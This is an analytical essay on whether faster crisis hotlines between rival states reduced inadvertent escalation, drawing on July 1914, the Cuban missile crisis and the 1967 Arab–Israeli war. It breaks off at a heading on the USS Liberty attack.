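# Did faster crisis communication channels improve outcomes between rival states?

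## What a crisis channel does and how its effect can be judged

A crisis channel is a standing arrangement that lets rival governments or armed forces contact each other quickly when an incident threatens to escalate. The best known is the Hotline, formally the Direct Communications Link, a written link between the leaders in Washington and Moscow that entered service in August 1963. Other governments have since copied it. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* lists lines between Moscow and Paris (1966), Moscow and London (1967), Washington and Beijing (1998), India and Pakistan (2004) and Greece and Turkey (2020), among others. Almost every line on the list connects at least one nuclear-armed state. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed on a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence and on faster work towards crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News,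 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

Supporters of crisis channels argue that quicker contact reduces misperception (wrong beliefs about what a rival has done, can do or intends) and therefore reduces inadvertent escalation, a rise in the level of conflict that neither side intended. American diplomats made this argument in a working paper of December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, in which some messages between the two leaders had taken many hours. They wrote that in a crisis one side can easily take an accident for a deliberate act, and that "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response". A fast line would let the other side explain. When Washington and Moscow signed the Hotline agreement, Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called it a first step towards reducing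 the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". Twenty years later Reagan proposed a further link, between the two armed forces, for the rapid exchange of technical information, "thereby preventing misunderstanding in a crisis". *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, applies similar reasoning to AI and urges the American and Chinese governments to build channels before a crisis requires them.

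Strategists also saw other uses for the channels. Thomas Schelling, whom Miller treats as the father of the idea, thought enemies would need to talk to keep a war limited and, above all, to end one. But governments presented the channels to the public mainly as protection against wars started by mistake, and that is the claim that can be tested against the historical record.

### Types of channel

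Channels differ in who talks to whom. A leader-to-leader line connects the people who can order a war or call one off. The American drafters of 1962 wanted to reserve this kind of link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, according to the passage that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces in *Hot Line Agreements*.

A notification office works at a lower level and handles routine traffic. Its staff are on duty around the clock and exchange notifications, which are messages in an agreed format that report a defined event, such as a missile launch, and need not open a conversation. The leading example is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs), which Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement. Procedures between armed forces operate even closer to the event. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea (INCSEA),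 for example, gives crews rules for operating near each other and lets the two navies settle mishaps between themselves. Miller describes the leaders' line as a tool for managing a crisis that has already reached the leaders, and the lower-level arrangements as ways to stop an incident from reaching them.

People who call one channel better than another often fail to distinguish four properties. Speed is how soon a message arrives, and bandwidth is how much the channel can carry in a given time. Credibility is whether the receiver believes the message, and response is whether anyone answers.

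A channel's speed, bandwidth, credibility and likelihood of getting a response do not always improve together. The U.S. Department of State's text of the 1984 agreement to add fax machines to the Hotline specifies circuits of 4,800 bits per second, which let the two leaders exchange maps, charts and drawings as well as typed text. This increased bandwidth and speed, and may sometimes have increased credibility, since a chart can serve as evidence where a typed sentence cannot. According to Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, ordinary diplomatic communications were at least as fast as the Hotline by the late 1960s, yet leaders kept using it. Speed therefore cannot have been its only attraction. Between Washington and Beijing, the weak point has been response. Beijing rarely uses the agreed links when a crisis breaks out, according to an analysis in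 War on the Rocks, a defence-affairs site.

### End-to-end delay

The time that matters in a crisis runs from an event to the rival's decision about it. This end-to-end delay is a sum:

*detecting + authorising + drafting + transmitting + translating + interpreting + deciding*

Suppose a missile goes astray during an exercise and lands across the border in a rival state. The forces that fired it have to notice and report the error, a superior has to agree to tell the rival, and someone has to write the message. The message then has to reach the rival, whose staff translate and interpret it before their leader decides what to do. The invented figures below illustrate the arithmetic.

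| Step | Diplomatic cable (minutes) | Direct line (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detecting | 15 | 15 |
| Authorising | 60 | 60 |
| Drafting | 45 | 45 |
| Transmitting | 360 | 5 |
| Translating | 20 | 20 |
| Interpreting | 40 | 40 |
| Deciding | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **600** | **245** |

The direct line cuts the time from ten hours to about four because transmission was by far the slowest step. Making transmission instantaneous would save only another five minutes out of 245, or 2 per cent. With the direct line in place, officials spend an hour deciding whether to admit the accident at all, which is twelve times as long as the transmission takes.

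The effect of a delay also depends on the deadline. If the rival must settle on a response within five hours, a message sent by cable arrives too late, but one sent by the direct line arrives in time. With twelve hours, either would arrive in time, and with three, neither would. A faster line can therefore change the outcome only when the deadline falls between the two delivery times. The Hotline's designers had just lived through a crisis in which transmission was painfully slow, and they naturally treated it as typical, though it may not be.

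Each type of channel shortens different parts of the total delay. A direct line between leaders shortens transmission. An agreed format for notifications should shorten drafting, translation and interpretation, because the two sides settled the wording long before the event. A procedure between navies is meant to shorten authorising and deciding, since a captain can follow it without asking the capital. None of them does much to speed up detection, and a government cannot explain what its own forces have done until it finds out.

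The Hotline's founding text, the 1963 *Memorandum of Understanding*, reflects its narrow original aim. It requires each government to keep the link working continuously and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. It sets no duties for interpreting the messages, making decisions or replying.

Faster communication can also do harm. Miller, drawing partly on Schelling, points out that haste is dangerous in some crises and that a little ambiguity can let a leader back down without losing face. A line reserved for leaders also bypasses officials whose slower reports might have corrected the leaders' misunderstandings.

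### Why a delivered message may not be believed

In a speech in 1898, President William McKinley gave Spain what he thought was a strong warning to make major concessions over Cuba or face American military intervention. Spanish officials were worried mainly about American aid to the Cuban rebels, so they searched the speech for that subject and passed quickly over the paragraphs that McKinley considered vital. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) uses the episode to show that how people read a message depends on how well it fits what they already believe, as well as on its clarity. Delivering the speech faster would not have helped. In an earlier article, Jervis hypothesized more generally that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories they already hold, and that they do so more when the information is ambiguous, as early reports in a crisis usually are.

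Jervis also argues that governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because they assume their own peaceful motives are obvious. As American troops moved towards the Yalu River, on the border between Korea and China, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he assumed the Chinese understood that the Americans were no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed it to unremitting hostility.

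*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows that even receivers who, unlike Jervis's, make no mistakes may have to disregard what they hear. War is costly, so two rational governments should be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute $100 and a war would cost each side $20. If both expect an even chance of victory, war is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than that. If each is certain of winning, war is worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Rational governments with the same information would not disagree so badly, so at least one must know something the other does not about its own strength or willingness to fight.

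Fearon argues that governments have an incentive to misrepresent what they know to each other, because each wants a good bargain as well as peace. In his model, state A seizes a share *x* of a disputed good, where *x* is between 0 and 1, and state B either accepts this or fights. If A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost B an amount *c*, then B keeps 1 − *x* by accepting and can expect 1 − *p* − *c* from fighting. B therefore accepts any *x* up to *p* + *c*, but A does not know *c*. Suppose B can announce beforehand what it would fight for. If A took less after a tough announcement, B would make one whatever its true cost of war, and A would learn nothing from it. In any equilibrium where A does not choose its share at random, A takes the same share whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as with no communication.

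Such an announcement is cheap talk, a statement that a liar could make as easily as an honest sender. Sometimes a government has no more credible way to communicate. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, who had better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan could not resolve this disagreement by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and a full explanation of how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

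The alternative is a costly signal, an act or disclosure that a deceiver would be reluctant to make. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and staking a leader's standing at home. These signal resolve, and he notes that they may raise the risk of war. A crisis channel often has to carry the opposite message, that an act was unintended or that no attack is coming. Governments still have an incentive to lie, because one that struck on purpose would also like to escape retaliation, but here the costly signals are things like flight data, access for inspectors or a visible stand-down of the unit responsible.

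Other scholars think talk can do more. In Trager's model, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threatened state has options besides backing down or standing firm, such as mobilising or trying to drain its rival's resources. Because a hostile statement then has consequences for whoever makes it, diplomatic statements can change beliefs about intentions. In Trager's simulations, such communication makes conflict less likely. Fearon himself allows an exception where the same states meet often enough, in similar enough situations, to build reputations. Casler (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, lists reputation, the balance of power, the type of regime and personal impressions as things that make a sender seem sincere.

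Simon and Simon suggest that when both leaders see the situation as a crisis and write to each other privately, choosing the Hotline invites each to act as if they trusted the other for the time being. If that is right, a channel can add credibility for reasons unrelated to its speed. None of these arguments is a reason to think that a message is more believable because it arrives sooner.

### A worked example

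Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, separates the two effects. A missile from country A hits country B. B's leader puts the chance that the strike was deliberate at 0.4 and the chance that it was an accident at 0.6. Then a message arrives: it was an accident. The leader reckons that A would send these words with probability 0.95 if they were true and 0.7 if they were false. Belief in a deliberate strike becomes

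(0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.28 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.33

Suppose instead that the message comes with evidence, such as flight data and maintenance records, which an honest sender would supply just as readily but a deceiver would supply only one time in ten. Then the figure is

(0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.04 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.07

Transmission time appears in neither line. Speed determines only whether the message arrives before the decision.

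How much this matters depends on how sure the leader must be before retaliating. The bare message changes the decision only if the threshold for retaliation lies between 0.33 and 0.4, while the documented message changes it for any threshold between 0.07 and 0.4. A more suspicious leader, of the kind Jervis thinks common, might start at 0.7; the bare message would lower that to 0.63 and the documented one to 0.20. Fearon's model is the limiting case, in which liars send the message as often as honest senders do, so the message does not change the leader's belief.

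Silence is also evidence. On the original figures, an honest sender fails to write 5 per cent of the time and a deceiver 30 per cent. A leader who hears nothing and is sure the line works should therefore raise the probability of a deliberate strike from 0.4 to 0.8. If one side leaves a dependable channel unused, the other can be more alarmed than if there were no channel.

### What would count as evidence

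For a channel to have changed the outcome of a crisis, a message sent over it must have arrived before the rival's decision, when no other route would have been in time. The message must also have led the receiver to revise a belief and act differently as a result. The best evidence would be the receiving government's minutes showing that a decision was pending, that officials discussed the message, and that they dropped a plan because of it. Peace after an exchange of messages is much weaker evidence. FAS states that the Hotline "proved its worth", but mostly cites occasions when leaders used it and later agreements to modernise it.

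Serious crises are rare, and a short run of peaceful outcomes proves very little about a channel's effect. If one crisis in twenty would lead to war without a channel, five in a row would still end peacefully about 77 per cent of the time. The records are also thin. Simon and Simon found that released documents allowed them to assess the Hotline only during the Cold War. They studied two crises, in 1967 and 1973, chosen partly for the available documents, and often had to judge Soviet behaviour through Western sources. Because both crises ended well, they can help identify possible causes of a good outcome but cannot show how often a channel fails.

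Jervis points out that even with every document available, historians have to separate what leaders believed from what they wanted others to think they believed, and a state's intentions may remain unknowable. Correcting a misperception also does not always lead to peace. Jervis argues that Britain and France would have fought Hitler earlier if they had understood him.

Timing also makes the comparison harder, because rivals tend to build channels when they are already trying to get along. Officials had raised the idea of a direct link as early as 1958, but the Soviet Union did not accept it until April 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If later crises were calmer, the fear caused by that crisis may be the reason. Leaders also choose when to use a line, so it will look more effective than it is if they use it when they already want to calm things down, and less effective than it is if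 they save it for the worst emergencies.

The cases where channels helped most may have left almost no record. When a duty officer logs notice of a missile test and no alarm follows, the log entry is the same whether the notice prevented a crisis or only confirmed what radar operators expected. Experiments and statistics covering many conflicts partly avoid this problem, but their evidence comes from situations somewhat different from the superpower crises that the first channels were meant for.

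## July 1914 and October 1962: two crises before direct lines

In July 1914 the rulers of Germany and Russia could telegraph each other within hours, but their countries were at war by 1 August. In October 1962 a letter from the Soviet leader took nearly twelve hours to reach the American president, and the two governments still settled the crisis. Two cases cannot show how speed affects the risk of war, because these crises differed in many other ways, including the number of governments involved and the existence of nuclear weapons. But many of the messages record the time as well as the date, so historians can work out where delays occurred and what leaders did when a message arrived.

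### The telegraph in July 1914

Before the telegraph, a government could wait weeks or months for news from a distant capital. The telegraph cut the wait to less than a day. *Under the Wire* (Steury 2004), a review of David Nickles's book of the same name, describes how foreign ministries then sent more instructions and demanded more reports, and ambassadors lost much of their freedom to act alone. Embassy staff had to encode and encipher each message, so their workload grew sharply. Telegrams were also expensive. On 13 July 1914 the American vice-consul general in Budapest, under orders to economise, sent his warnings of war by post, and they reached Washington on 27 July.

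The crisis began on 28 June, when an assassin in Sarajevo killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with a German promise of support, prepared an ultimatum. The French president was due to visit Russia, Serbia's protector, from 20 to 23 July. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, Vienna held the ultimatum until the visit ended so that France and Russia could not coordinate their response in person. Austria-Forum's *The First World War* recounts that when Vienna learned the president would leave about an hour late, it told its envoy to deliver the note at 6 p.m. on 23 July. That evening a Russian diplomat in Belgrade telegraphed home that Serbia had 48 hours to accept, according to the first document in Project Rastko's *The Russian Orange Book (1914)*. Fast communication thus helped Vienna leave its opponents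 less time to consult.

Serbia replied on 25 July, accepting almost everything but refusing to let Austrian officials take part in the murder investigation. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, who had been on a cruise until 27 July, read the reply on the morning of the 28th and concluded that Austria no longer had grounds for war. *Cousins on the Brink* (Žukas, 2026) reports that his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not pass the Kaiser's full instruction on to Vienna. Austria-Hungary declared war that day in a telegram marked 11:10 a.m. in Baruch College's reproduction. The Kaiser had read Serbia's reply more than two days after it was given, and a faster wire would have saved almost none of that time.

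The Kaiser and his cousin Tsar Nicholas II of Russia then began to telegraph each other directly. They wrote in English, which both spoke fluently.

| Sent | From | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July, 1:00 a.m. | Tsar | Asks the Kaiser to restrain Austria |
| 29 July, 1:45 a.m. | Kaiser | Promises to urge Austria towards an understanding with Russia |
| 29 July, 6:30 p.m. | Kaiser | Warns that Russian military measures would endanger his mediation |
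| 29 July, 8:20 p.m. | Tsar | Asks why the German ambassador's message had a very different tone |
| 30 July, 1:20 a.m. | Tsar | Explains that Russia decided on its military measures five days earlier |
| 30 July, 3:30 p.m. | Kaiser | Places the responsibility for peace or war on the Tsar |
| 31 July | Kaiser | Asks Russia to stop its military measures |
| 31 July | Tsar | Replies to earlier messages that stopping is technically impossible |
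| 1 August | Tsar | Asks for a guarantee that German mobilisation does not mean war |
| 1 August | Kaiser | Demands an immediate and affirmative answer |

The telegrams' texts and most of their times come from *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, which gives 1:20 a.m. for both telegrams of 30 July. Žukas puts the Kaiser's at 3:30 p.m. The wording supports the later time, because the Kaiser refers to a "communication by you" about Russian mobilisation against Austria, and the Tsar first mentioned measures already in force in his own telegram of 1:20 a.m.

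One of these messages did change a decision. On 29 July the Tsar gave in to his ministers and generals and signed an order for general mobilisation, which would have called up the whole Russian army. Žukas writes that when the Kaiser's telegram arrived that evening, the Tsar cancelled the order within 20 minutes and limited mobilisation to the forces facing Austria. No letter could have arrived in time. But the effect lasted less than a day. On 30 July the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded the Tsar to order general mobilisation after all.

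Speed also produced confusion. The first two telegrams crossed in transit, as did the two of 31 July. The Tsar's question about the ambassador's tone went unanswered for about nineteen hours, though a telegraphed reply could have reached him that same evening. The Kaiser and the ambassador were giving him different versions of German policy, and he had to guess which to believe.

### Whether speed or intentions decided the outcome

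Nickles argues in *Under the Wire* that faster diplomatic disputes led statesmen to make more emotional decisions and gave a belligerent public more influence over them. Officials had previously had days or weeks between messages to cool down and consider alternatives. Žukas, drawing on Nickles, adds that the flood of telegrams in July 1914 made orderly decisions harder. The French ambassador to Russia wrote in his diary on 27 July that the telegrams and calls had left his head spinning. Kern's history of how new technology altered people's sense of time, *The Culture of Time and Space, 1880-1918* (1983), also lists more complicated diplomacy among the telephone's effects.

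Steury objects that speed "certainly was not the issue" in 1914, since Vienna took more than three weeks to issue its ultimatum. That holds for the first 25 days of the crisis, but Nickles's argument better fits the last nine, when governments were answering each other within hours. Even then, governments chose to set the short deadlines that the telegraph made practicable. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours, and Germany gave Russia less than a day to cancel its mobilisation.

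German war plans also left little time for negotiation. They called for a quick defeat of France before Russia could bring its full army into action, so each day of Russian mobilisation made the plan less likely to work. On 31 July the Tsar gave his "solemn word" that his troops would do nothing provocative while negotiations continued. A telephone line between the palaces would not have made this promise more credible, because he could have given it without meaning it, while his army's preparations were harder to fake and suggested the opposite.

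Historians still disagree about how much the governments wanted war. In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military timetables overwhelmed diplomacy, and is astonished by how little thought the continental governments gave to the terms of a settlement. Otte, in *July Crisis*, calls the war largely inadvertent and blames a near-collective failure of statecraft.

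Historians disagree about the telegrams in the same way. Bethmann Hollweg drafted the Kaiser's first telegram, and the German historian Fritz Fischer described the Kaiser's efforts as theatre, meant to make Russia look like the aggressor. Most recent historians in Žukas's survey are less harsh, and think the exchange could delay decisions but not reverse them. None of these accounts gives much reason to think that faster messages would have kept the peace. Nickles's argument implies that slower ones might have helped, but that is hard to test, because a government that wanted war could have used the extra time to prepare for it.

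### Message times in October 1962

In mid-October 1962, American reconnaissance flights revealed that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October. By the 26th, he and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, were discussing settlement terms in messages that took longer to arrive than the Kaiser's had in 1914.

| Event | Moscow time | Washington time |
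|---|---|---|
| Messenger brings Khrushchev's first letter to the US embassy | 26 Oct, 4:43 p.m. | 26 Oct, 9:43 a.m. |
| Embassy dates its telegram containing the translation | 26 Oct, 7:00 p.m. | 26 Oct, noon |
| The letter reaches the White House | 27 Oct, 4:15 a.m. | 26 Oct, 9:15 p.m. |
| Radio Moscow broadcasts a second letter | 27 Oct, afternoon | 27 Oct, morning |
| State Department telegraphs Kennedy's reply | 28 Oct, 3:05 a.m. | 27 Oct, 8:05 p.m. |
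| Radio Moscow broadcasts Khrushchev's agreement to withdraw | 28 Oct, about 5 p.m. | 28 Oct, about 9 a.m. |
| White House releases Kennedy's answer | 29 Oct, 12:35 a.m. | 28 Oct, 4:35 p.m. |

Moscow was seven hours ahead of Washington until 28 October, when American clocks went back and the gap became eight.

The first letter took 11 hours and 32 minutes to get from the embassy door to the White House, according to the times in the State Department's notes to Khrushchev (1962), *Khrushchev to Kennedy*. Two hours and 17 minutes passed before the embassy dated its telegram, and translation took up at least part of that time. Coding, transmitting, decoding and passing on the letter took the remaining nine and a quarter hours, four-fifths of the total. The American diplomats who proposed a direct line that December were therefore right about where most of the delay occurred.

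Khrushchev avoided the delay in official delivery by using the radio. Radio Moscow broadcast his second letter, which he copied to U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, while the official text was still on its way. Kennedy did much the same. According to the heading of Kennedy (1962), *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, officials had already given the text to the Soviet embassy in Washington and to the press. The next day, in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), Kennedy replied to a broadcast "even though the official text has not yet reached me".

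Khrushchev's second letter was broadcast by radio, which was fast but public. It demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, a condition absent from the first letter. Turkey, an American ally, heard the demand when Kennedy did, which made it harder for him to agree. Neither the embassies nor the radio offered both speed and privacy, as a direct line would have.

### Which dangers a direct line would have removed

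In a June 1963 speech that Miller quotes, Kennedy said that a direct line should help each side avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions". The October 1962 crisis supports that claim more strongly for some of its dangers than for others.

Khrushchev's two contradictory letters are the best case for a direct line. In the first, he suggested that he could remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy had this offer for about twelve hours before the second letter arrived, in which Khrushchev demanded more. With a direct line, Kennedy would have had nearly a day and might have accepted the first offer before it changed. He could also have asked which letter represented the Soviet position, instead of relying on his advisers' speculation. But a direct line would not have prevented Khrushchev from changing his mind.

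On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey, provided that Moscow kept this secret. The Americans refused to put the assurance in writing, so a conversation in person suited this part of the settlement better than a written link would have.

Earlier that day a Soviet missile crew in Cuba had shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane, killing its pilot. Officers on the island had given the order without Moscow's approval, but Kennedy's advisers could not know that and had to consider whether the Kremlin had decided to escalate. Khrushchev could have used a direct line to tell them that his forces had acted without permission, but only after he had learned this himself and decided to admit it. His first account to Kennedy might not have been accurate,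 since he attributed the shooting to the Cubans in a letter to Fidel Castro on 28 October. Kennedy held back from retaliating even though he had received no explanation.

American warships dropped small practice charges to try to force Soviet submarines to the surface, not knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. Washington had told Moscow about this signalling procedure some days earlier, but Soviet submarine officers later said that the information never reached them. By some accounts, the captain of one submarine, B-59, who was out of contact with Moscow, thought war might have begun and considered firing his nuclear torpedo until another officer talked him out of it. A line between the capitals would have made no difference, because the communication failure was between Moscow and its own crews.

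A second U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East on 27 October because of a navigational error. The designers of a direct line had this kind of accident in mind. Kennedy explained the flight more than a day later, in his letter of 28 October. The Soviet government had not retaliated in the meantime, but with a direct line it could have learned sooner what the aircraft was doing.

Time to think did help at one stage of the crisis. When Kennedy's advisers learned of the missiles on 16 October, many favoured an air strike, but over the next six days most came to support a blockade. They had those days because the Soviet government did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, not because communication was slow. There is less evidence that the delays of 26 to 28 October helped, and a leader with a fast line can still take time to answer.

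### From the first proposals to the 1963 memorandum

The idea of a direct line predates the Cuban crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, proposed one to American officials in 1958. In 1960 Gorkin raised it with Khrushchev and Kennedy, and both were interested. Secretary of State Dean Rusk recommended that Kennedy propose a telephone link at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but nobody brought it up. A crisis over Berlin revived the idea that summer, and the United States formally proposed a link in April 1962. In June the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty that included such a link.

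The negotiations then stalled. Both governments had accepted the principle of a direct line before October 1962, but the missile crisis made it more urgent. The United States renewed its proposal in December, Moscow accepted it the following April, and the two governments signed the memorandum on 20 June 1963.

By then the planners had chosen a teleprinter, a machine that prints messages typed at the other end, instead of a telephone. They wanted messages to travel quickly, but Simon and Simon explain that they feared voice calls would lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, clumsy phrasing and mistranslation. Text would give each leader time to consider the other's words and choose his own.

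The annex to the memorandum specified a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow for messages, and a radio circuit through Tangier for the operators at each end to coordinate their work. Each country supplied the other with teleprinters in its own alphabet, so that the leaders could write in their own languages and leave translation to the receiving side.

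## The Washington–Moscow hotline in the 1967 Arab–Israeli war

For almost four years after it opened, the Hotline carried little except New Year's greetings. The first substantive messages came during the war of 5–10 June 1967, in which Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, the United States backed Israel, and both superpowers had warships in the Mediterranean, so each feared that the side it supported would drag it into a war with the other superpower.

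The two governments exchanged 20 messages over the six days, 9 from Moscow and 11 from Washington, according to the list in The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. Nineteen passed between the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson. The other repeated a telegram from Secretary of State Dean Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. In a close study of the Soviet side of the exchange, Simon and Simon (2017) found that the Soviet messages averaged 99 words in Russian and the American ones 167 in English, and that no message exceeded 500 words. Kosygin began all but one of the exchanges.

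Typed notes on the American copies show when most messages left one capital, when they reached the other and when the president saw a translation. Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reproduces them from the State Department's documentary history, *Foreign Relations of the United States*. No comparable records are available from Moscow, where the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, probably approved most of Kosygin's messages. Times below are in Washington time, seven hours behind Moscow, unless otherwise noted.

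### Silence before the war

The crisis began on 12 May, when the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, expelled United Nations peacekeepers from the Sinai Peninsula and then closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, which Israel regarded as an act of war. Neither superpower used the Hotline before the war. Kosygin and Johnson wrote to each other on 27 and 28 May through ordinary diplomatic channels. Kosygin warned that Soviet restraint would not last if Arab interests suffered, and Johnson proposed that the two governments act in parallel. Kosygin did not reply. Their ambassadors met twice at the UN, but the two governments sent each other no more messages until the war began.

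Simon and Simon blame the Soviet Union for this silence, since it was turning down every offer to negotiate. But Johnson did not use the line either, even for his appeal of 28 May, which was the kind of message it was meant to carry. Faster delivery would probably not have helped, since Kosygin had a week to answer and chose not to. Neither leader controlled the decision that started the war. On the evening of 5 June Johnson told the British prime minister that he had received no advance indication of an attack and had expected "at least a clean week for diplomacy". Israel had not told him it would attack, so he could not have warned Moscow.

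### 5 June: the first message

Israeli aircraft began bombing Egyptian airfields at about 2 a.m. At 5:25 Rusk telegraphed Gromyko, through the American embassy in Moscow, that Washington was dismayed by the fighting and wanted the UN Security Council to stop it. Kosygin's first Hotline message left Moscow at 7:47 and arrived at 7:59, and Johnson had a translation at 8:15. Kosygin wrote that the great powers had a duty to end the conflict at once, and that he hoped Washington would use its influence on Israel. He also asked whether Johnson was standing by the machine. While Johnson was on his way to it, the Americans sent Rusk's telegram again, this time over the Hotline. Johnson replied at 8:57, agreeing with Kosygin and promising support for action at the UN.

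Rusk's text went by both the Hotline and the embassy, which allows a rough comparison of their speeds. The Hotline delivered it to the Soviet terminal in 18 minutes. By the embassy route, more than four hours passed after Rusk sent it before Washington received a report that the American chargé, the embassy's acting head, had handed it to Gromyko, though this includes the time the report took to come back. But the difference did not matter. Simon and Simon point out that Kosygin's message could have gone through an embassy and arrived a few hours later without losing any of its value. He gave no new facts and did not say what Moscow itself would do.

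There was also a small misunderstanding on the first day. American operators asked the operators in Moscow how to address Kosygin, and they answered "Comrade Kosygin". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* that when the president used it, Soviet officials wondered whether he was making fun of them.

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, gave a more dramatic account of that morning in an interview in the National Security Archive. He said the line ended at the Pentagon, he told a general to extend it to the White House, and he had to insist on waking the president. But in the recording of his call, McNamara told Johnson that the White House already had a connection. Johnson had also been taking calls about the war since about 4:35. These discrepancies are a reason to be cautious about McNamara's memories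 of 10 June.

### 6 June: where the time went

On 5 June the Security Council did not agree on a ceasefire, chiefly because its members were divided over whether troops should also withdraw. That evening the American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, and his Soviet counterpart, Nikolai Fedorenko, discussed a draft that combined an immediate ceasefire with "prompt withdrawal" behind the armistice lines. At about 10 p.m. they reached an impasse, and Fedorenko asked for time to consult Moscow, where it was 5 a.m. The Politburo had already decided what Kosygin would write to Johnson and had gone home.

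| Step | Washington time | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---:|
| Politburo session ends | 5 June, about 8 p.m. | – |
| Moscow transmits Kosygin's message | 6 June, 5:34 a.m. | 9 h 34 min |
| American terminal receives it | 5:43 a.m. | 9 min |
| Johnson receives a translation | 5:50 a.m. | 7 min |
| Johnson approves his reply | 10:03 a.m. | 4 h 13 min |
| Washington transmits the reply | 10:21 a.m. | 18 min |
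| Soviet terminal receives it | 10:43 a.m. | 22 min |
| **Total** | | **14 h 43 min** |

The two transmissions took 31 minutes, or 3.5 per cent of the total time. Almost all the rest was spent on each government's own decisions and paperwork. Simon and Simon, who count the time difference between the capitals as an hour longer, put the gap between the Politburo's decision and transmission at ten hours, which they cannot fully explain. At noon in Moscow, a Soviet deputy foreign minister told the American chargé that Kosygin had written "last night", although the message had not yet been sent. Simon and Simon suspect a slow bureaucracy and perhaps a misunderstanding between Moscow and Fedorenko. They also suggest that Soviet leaders may not have wanted to give the Americans a negotiating advantage by revealing their position overnight.

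In his reply, Johnson urged Kosygin to support Goldberg's draft. But Goldberg and Fedorenko had resumed meeting at 10 a.m., so Fedorenko learned the contents of Johnson's message from Goldberg before Moscow could send him instructions. The Soviet mission in New York depended on a slower, secure link to Moscow. Eventually another deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Semyonov, ignored the security rules and telephoned New York on an open line to say that new orders were coming. Under those orders, Fedorenko was to accept a ceasefire with withdrawal or, if he could not get that, a ceasefire alone.

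Fedorenko settled for a ceasefire without a withdrawal clause. Thompson recalled that Johnson's advisers were surprised and elated, because they would probably have accepted withdrawal too. "The Russians suffered from a communications problem," he said. Soviet diplomats thus seem to have given up a clause they could have had, though it might have changed little on the battlefield, since Israel did not fully observe even the simple ceasefire until 10 June. Kosygin used the Hotline at 6:07 p.m. to tell Johnson that he accepted the agreement, some 50 minutes after Fedorenko had confirmed this to Goldberg.

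Johnson's reply also helped end Soviet media accusations that the United States had taken part in the Israeli attack. Egypt had claimed that planes from American aircraft carriers had joined it. Johnson reminded Kosygin that he knew where the carriers were. According to a footnote in the State Department's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Soviet ships had shadowed the carriers constantly since 2 June and could confirm that they had stayed at least 200 miles from Egypt, Syria and Israel. American diplomats had already complained through ordinary channels, with little result. After Johnson's message, Moscow questioned its ships' crews, who reported no American involvement, and the accusation disappeared from Soviet media.

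Johnson's denial was believable because Moscow could check it. The Hotline helped by putting the complaint in front of Kosygin under Johnson's name, but the few hours it saved made little difference. The success was incomplete because Kosygin, who had never believed the accusation himself, did not tell Johnson about the inquiry. So Johnson raised the matter again on 7 June, by which time seven Arab states had broken relations with the United States, and once more on 10 June.

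On 7 June each leader sent one message. Kosygin wrote that he wanted further action from the Security Council. Fedorenko then introduced a resolution there without the customary prior consultation with Goldberg. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat in New York, later explained that Moscow had ordered an immediate meeting and said that Washington already knew. If this referred to Kosygin's message, the leaders' correspondence had led their diplomats to talk to each other less.

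### 8 June: the attack on the USS *Liberty*

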